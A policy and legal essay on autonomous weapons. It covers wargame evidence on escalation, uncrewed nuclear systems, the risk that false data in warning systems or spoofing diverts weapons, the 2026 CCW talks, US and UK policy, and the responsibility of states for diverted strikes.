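In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a crisis. The players played out a future conflict in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies, all of which had large numbers of these systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the players' moves.

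In the wargame, the United States began with a cyber-attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision system, but this had little effect. It then held exercises with Japan around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set its ships' missile defences to full autonomy, while China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

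China then turned to submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired a full-scale missile attack at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

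RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Two other causes are easier to see in the sequence of moves. The American players didn't understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's moves, and the Chinese side seems to have treated attacks on uncrewed craft as low-risk because nobody died. RAND judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, and less likely when people make the decisions and the forces are uncrewed. The American and Japanese side played closer to the second approach and was also slower to take the initiative.

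Governments have already disagreed about how to treat uncrewed craft. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American research organisation CNA, describes China's capture of an American underwater drone in 2016. China called the drone a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. The dispute did not lead to fighting, but the paper warns that the thresholds for such incidents are still ambiguous.

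RAND describes its report as exploratory. Other players might have made other choices, and no matching game was played with ordinary weapons, so it is impossible to tell how much the machines contributed. No move in the Japanese account involves a deceived sensor or a weapon that hit the wrong target. The game is therefore evidence that capable people can misread machines in a crisis, but not that a mistaken strike would have led to war. According to a War on the Rocks article, wargames can offer only qualitative insights, and anyone who wants quantitative rigour from them has misunderstood the method.

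*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, disagrees with earlier work and criticises it for relying on illustrative games that never tested its claims. CSIS ran two exercises in 2023 as a randomised trial. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with a rival. The organisers divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group knew about the rival's use of AI and the other was uncertain about it. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and most players combined military steps with diplomacy or other measures.

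This is useful evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes experienced officials reckless. But with about 15 players in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25 per cent of one group choosing an option and 75 per cent of the other. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves, so the two sides' machines couldn't escalate in response to each other. Like RAND, CSIS did not test how players would respond to a weapon that had gone wrong.

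Replacing the human players with AI hasn't settled the matter. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. It concludes that the source of AI escalation is not yet known.

### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Horowitz and his co-authors distinguish nuclear launch platforms, such as bombers and submarines, from delivery vehicles, such as missiles and torpedoes. A platform can return from patrol, while a delivery vehicle makes a one-way trip. Delivery vehicles have long operated without a crew, but platforms have so far had people on board.

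A state might want an uncrewed nuclear bomber because it could stay in the air much longer than a crewed one. American B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, and uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80. A state that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack would value this endurance most, and Horowitz and colleagues expect such states to accept riskier forms of autonomy. In 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. American officers have been much less keen. General Robin Rand, then in charge of the US Air Force's bombers, said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

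With nobody on board, control of the weapon depends on a radio link and the aircraft's own software. The link can fail, and someone may be able to hack it. Cutting the link prevents attacks through it, but not through other routes such as infected maintenance equipment, and it means that nobody can recall the aircraft. Programming the aircraft to return to base offers some protection, but a state can still lose an uncrewed aircraft, as happened with the RQ-170 that came down in Iran. If the lost aircraft carried a nuclear weapon, its loss could cause a grave crisis even without an explosion.

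A nuclear delivery vehicle that selected its own target would be even more dangerous, because it might hit the wrong country. No state is publicly known to have one. Writers discussing this risk most often mention Poseidon, also called Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in 2018 and said it was meant for coastal targets and aircraft carrier groups. In October 2025 he announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had powered it for a time. A few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry it. Putin's statement is the main source for the test, and it's hard to tell from public information whether Poseidon is ready for use.

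Another RAND paper argues that Poseidon would need some autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult. A Russian report suggested that it might use AI to evade the forces hunting it. Horowitz and colleagues cite the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, who disagrees and expects simple, reliable controls and a fairly direct route. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target. Based on public information, it is closer to a pre-programmed strike drone than to an autonomous weapon.

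An adversary couldn't spoof the satellite navigation of Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo while it was submerged, because the signals don't penetrate far into seawater. A small navigation error would also matter less with such a large warhead. The greater danger is that nobody could call the torpedo back. At its reported speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, so it could still explode the day after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting.

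### False data in warning and command systems

Much of the writing on AI and nuclear war concerns the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, warns that "inadvertent nuclear launches could stem from an unwitting reliance on false information". It lists communications between command centres, targeting data loaded before launch, and the position data that submarines use among the vulnerable points. An attacker might alter such data long before anyone noticed.

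Few of these claims concern autonomous weapons. People may still choose the target and order the launch, but based on false data. Unal and Lewis do mention Poseidon, but describe it as a submarine that can launch ballistic missiles, which doesn't match Putin's account. They consider the likelihood of attempted cyber-attacks on nuclear weapons systems relatively high and rising, but an attempt can fail, and even a successful attack need not lead to a launch.

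A warning system can also produce false results without an attacker. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to tell Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to report information that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program turned it into numbers that seemed to confirm those fears. This contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983. Better software wouldn't entirely solve this problem, because there is no data from a real nuclear first strike to train or test it on.

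Warning systems can also make errors more persuasive by reporting a conclusion instead of a measurement. The Soviet satellites detected flashes, but Stanislav Petrov's screen displayed a missile launch warning. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the word "flash" would have made the warning easier to doubt, though an operator would need more time to interpret it.

A mistaken conventional strike could damage a nuclear warning system by destroying a radar or a communications centre. Leaders might then have to decide whether they were losing their view of an incoming attack. This is probably the most plausible way an autonomous weapon could lead to nuclear war, but it would require several further errors after the strike.

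### Przewodów and the case for scepticism

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. Early news reports cited an American official as saying the missile was Russian. Poland, a NATO member, raised the readiness of some of its forces and considered calling for formal consultations with its allies, but nobody retaliated. The next day, the Polish president and NATO's secretary general said that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile and that they saw no sign of a deliberate attack. Ukraine's president at first disputed that the missile was Ukrainian.

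Sceptics can point to many similar cases. Pakistan did not retaliate for the BrahMos, and the Baltic states treated dozens of stray drones as a problem for air defence and diplomacy. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often increased tension. They also cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen.

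Many deceived weapons miss or crash, and few of the drones that strayed into the Baltic states hit a building. An autonomous weapon would search for new targets, but it might find none and hold its fire.

A larger war would require a chain of further events. Suppose a wrong strike has a 1 per cent chance of hitting something important. The victim then has a 10 per cent chance of taking it for an attack and a 10 per cent chance of retaliating if so, and the retaliation has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a major war. Altogether that is

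0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

These figures are guesses, and the calculation can mislead in the same way as the one for 100 independent weapons, because a severe crisis would raise all four probabilities at once. If they rose to 10, 50, 50 and 10 per cent, the result would be 1 in 400.

The historical record can't rule out a risk of that size. Even if there had been 50 comparable incidents and none had led to war, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, since at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no wars. The known incidents are also comparable only with small failures. At Przewodów, one missile killed two people, and it probably came from a country that Poland was helping. If 100 missiles had hit Polish towns within ten minutes, the government would have found it much harder to believe it was an accident and would have had much less freedom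 to wait.

People also need time to exercise restraint. Suppose two fleets of autonomous weapons return fire automatically, and each takes ten seconds to respond. They could exchange 30 attacks in five minutes, before either government had worked out that the first was a mistake. No military is publicly known to have set its offensive weapons to respond this way, and a government could avoid the risk by requiring human approval before any reply.

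Past restraint is good evidence that a single stray weapon is unlikely to start a war, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a whole fleet failed at once. Such a failure could kill a great many people even if every government stayed calm. Poland and NATO could take a day to examine what had happened at Przewodów because no further missiles were falling on Poland. Had the missile destroyed an air-defence radar while others were still in the air, waiting for evidence would itself have been risky.

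## What law and military policy require

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, endorsed 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under one principle, which covers some of the attacks described earlier, a state that develops or acquires such a weapon should consider physical security, "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)", and the risk that terrorists might obtain it.

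None of the 11 principles is binding, and a state can comply with the one on data spoofing by considering the threat and then doing nothing about it. It is also unclear whether "data spoofing" includes a counterfeit satellite signal, since people disagree about whether that is a cyber-attack. The phrase does not cover jamming or decoys. Another principle calls for risk assessments and mitigation during design, testing and deployment, which is broad enough to include jamming and decoys.

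### Safeguards in the Geneva drafts

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's *Rolling text* of December 2025 says states should ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon without a radio link could qualify by carrying a self-destruct timer. The draft says states should also limit the weapon's types of targets, its area of operation, the length of its mission and the number of attacks it can make alone, which would reduce what Scharre calls its damage potential.

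The draft never mentions hacking, spoofing or jamming. It calls for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments, which could be read as requiring simulated interference. But a state could also test its weapon in realistic terrain and weather with a perfect satellite signal and claim to have met the standard. On this point the draft is weaker than the 2019 principle.

The draft also bars states from using an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires, and this more general prohibition may matter more. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, called the prohibition essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a comment on a later draft from July. A lawyer could argue that nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon that an enemy can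 redirect, but few governments are likely to accept the argument in that form because it would also apply to many satellite-guided missiles already in service.

The July draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments. The ICRC wanted to keep both provisions, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To illustrate the risk of targeting other objects, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A weapon limited to tanks should not attack the bus, but it might if its vision model misclassified the bus as a tank.

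### The September 2026 text

The experts adopted their final report by consensus. The formal date of adoption is 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at a preparatory meeting the following week that the report also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine transcript). These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

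The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair explains an exception for a "specific group of targets". The exception covers a group that people have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon is still autonomous if people give it only a category, such as missile launchers, and it determines which objects to attack.

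Several provisions changed in the final days. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explains why he removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties states already have. Germany, Austria, Brazil and several other states regretted the loss of the paragraph but didn't block the text.

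The same draft added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgment and control. Sri Lanka objected that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, according to a United Nations transcript of that afternoon's debate. Under that wording, a commander could say that control was not feasible once enemy jamming had cut the link. The draft also dropped "explainable" but kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". The adopted text omitted all four words, along with references to design, development and ethical considerations, Human Rights Watch reports.

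Human Rights Watch attributes the weaker text to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia and the United States disagreed over a clause saying that the law of war applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States objected because some rules apply only to particular weapons, such as mines. Russia wanted to keep the clause and asked the United States to explain its objection.

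Despite the deletions, a state still has to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects to use it lawfully, so it can't ignore predictability. But "reliable" gave engineers and testers something definite to check, and "traceable" would have helped investigators. A lawyer from Nottingham University told the meeting that traceability should mean being able to record and reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Such a record could show investigators that a weapon had received a false satellite position.

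States also disagree about what the remaining words require. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the later meeting that human control was important, but that each state should decide how to exercise it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that governments would treat the safeguards as optional and pick among them. Türkiye's and Russia's statements suggest that this fear was reasonable.

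### What the review conference decided

The experts sent their text to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the members instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

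Around 100 countries at the conference favoured binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the main military powers, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out.

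A dedicated treaty is unlikely before 2028. Until then, the general law of war sets the legal limits, and national policies contain the most specific technical requirements.

### American and British policy

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 deals with sensor attacks much more directly than the Geneva drafts. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of unintended engagements. The 2023 version appears to still be in force.

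The directive requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. A test with a perfect satellite signal would therefore not be enough. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator for further input. Its protection against tampering and cyber-attack must match the harm that interference could cause. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

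Senior officials have to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the weapon enters service. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships or bases against missiles.

These are sensible requirements, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require a way to recall every weapon. Spoofing can also defeat the rule on time and area, as it can any geofence. The Pentagon enforces the directive on itself, and recent cuts to its testing office, which GAO criticised, could make it harder to find out whether a weapon works against a determined adversary.

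Britain's policy is less specific. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and secure, and to keep meeting its performance standards in new conditions. An official could interpret these requirements as including a duty to test against spoofing, but the American directive is more explicit that tests must include an enemy's countermeasures. Both governments accept that a person may have control only before launch.

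### Reviewing a new weapon

A state that has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must review each new weapon before using it. Article 36 requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

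The article doesn't prescribe any tests. Reviewers usually consider a weapon's normal or expected use, and they don't have to foresee every possible misuse. On a front where jammers flood every GPS band, interference is part of normal use, so a review based only on tests with clear signals would assess conditions that the weapon will seldom meet. A review could reasonably exclude a rare and ingenious spoofing attack as an enemy's misuse of the weapon.

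The December 2025 draft called for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. But an enemy can make a weapon much less safe without anyone modifying it, for example by building a better spoofer or by recovering a crashed drone and studying its vision model. A careful state would repeat the review when it learned of such a threat, but the draft didn't expressly require this.

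### Precautions when spoofing is likely

Under Article 57 of the same treaty, the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Most states accept these rules as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the rules don't require an army to wait for a perfect weapon.

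If nobody can recall an autonomous weapon, commanders have to take most of these precautions before launch. A commander who knows that the enemy is spoofing satellite signals could choose a weapon that also checks its position against a map, or plan a route further from a border. Shorter missions and smaller search areas reduce the number of wrong objects a diverted weapon could find. The commander could also send the weapon to fixed coordinates instead of having it search for new targets. If none of this reduces the expected harm enough, the commander must not launch.

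Suppose a commander plans to launch 100 weapons and expects spoofing to divert two of them. Each diverted weapon has a 10 per cent chance of hitting an occupied building, and such a hit kills five people on average. The expected number of civilian deaths from diversion is

2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1

If the weapons search for targets and this makes a diverted one five times as likely to hit an occupied building, the expected number of deaths rises to five. The commander then has to weigh these deaths, and any expected near the intended target, against the military advantage. The rule covers harm that an attacker may be expected to cause, and the commander in this example expects deaths from diverted weapons. Some lawyers would count only harm from a weapon that works as intended and treat the rest as accidents, but I think that is hard to defend once diversions happen regularly.

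Article 57 also says that an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military. People disagree about what this means for a weapon that its operators can't contact. On one view, the duty applies only to someone who can stop the attack. Artillery, for example, is considered legal even though a gunner can't call back a shell. On another view, a state can't avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that leaves nobody able to fulfil it. The ICRC has long called for supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time.

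The comparison with artillery works well for a short flight to a known target. It is much weaker for a drone that searches for two hours, because much can change in that time and the drone selects the target after its user has lost contact. The law doesn't clearly require every such weapon to have an abort link, but the longer and more widely a weapon searches without one, the more its user has to do beforehand to make a wrong strike unlikely. When the first weapon in a raid hits a wrong target, the duty to suspend the attack clearly applies to the weapons that haven't been launched.

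### Who is responsible for a diverted weapon?

Suppose one state launches an autonomous weapon, its enemy spoofs the weapon's satellite receiver, and the weapon hits a bus full of civilians. Under general rules published in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state is responsible for such harm if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so the launch is attributable to the state that ordered it, and the spoofing is attributable to the enemy state whose forces carried it out. The disagreement is mainly about which state breached an obligation.

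The launching state is arguably at fault because it sent an autonomous weapon into interference that it knew about. It broke the law of war if it failed to take feasible precautions, even though the enemy helped cause the strike. If it took all feasible precautions, the strike may be an accident for which nobody is responsible under the law of war.

A strike on a country outside the war also violates that country's territory. Some lawyers think this is a breach even without fault, while others would require intent or carelessness. The launching state could plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it impossible to comply. The excuse fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk. Ukraine could have made this argument more easily when its first drone strayed into Estonia in 2025 than after dozens had followed. Its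 right to defend itself against Russia doesn't obviously excuse harm to Estonia either.

The legal case against a state that diverts an incoming weapon depends heavily on what the state did. Any state may defend itself against such a weapon, and a defender who jams a drone's receiver usually doesn't know where the drone will come down, so few lawyers would call the jamming an attack on whatever the drone hits. The defender must still take constant care to spare civilians, which might rule out pushing armed drones towards a nearby town when a safer defence is available.

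The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines a cyber-attack in war as an operation reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. If the same test applies to spoofing, a state that deliberately steers an enemy's drone into a hospital has attacked the hospital, just as if it had fired its own missile. With an autonomous weapon, a spoofer could also act less directly, by moving the search area over a town and leaving the weapon to find a target there. If the weapon then hits a bus, the spoofer didn't choose that bus, but could reasonably have expected the weapon to hit something like it.

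The state that launched the weapon and the state that sent the false signal can both be responsible. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel off Albania, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice didn't establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. Albania had to pay for the damage. By the same reasoning, a careless launching state would still be responsible even if someone else had supplied the false signal. The judgment also suggests that a state which knows its weapon has gone astray should warn the country in the weapon's path, as Pakistan said India should have done after the BrahMos launch.

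I think both states should share responsibility when the launching state ignored a known risk and its enemy steered the weapon on purpose. If the enemy only jammed an incoming weapon, the launching state should bear most of the responsibility. If the launching state took every feasible precaution and the enemy deliberately chose a civilian target, the enemy should bear nearly all of it.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. A commander whose weapon was spoofed would be hard to convict of this because they normally have no such intention, though some courts applying other rules have also accepted recklessness as sufficient. Someone who knowingly used a spoofer to steer a drone into a hospital would be easier to convict, if prosecutors could prove it.

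Victims would struggle to prove any of these claims without the weapon's flight log, which may not survive the strike. A state that wanted to defend its conduct could record the mission settings and the known interference at launch, and fit the weapon with a recorder that might survive the impact.
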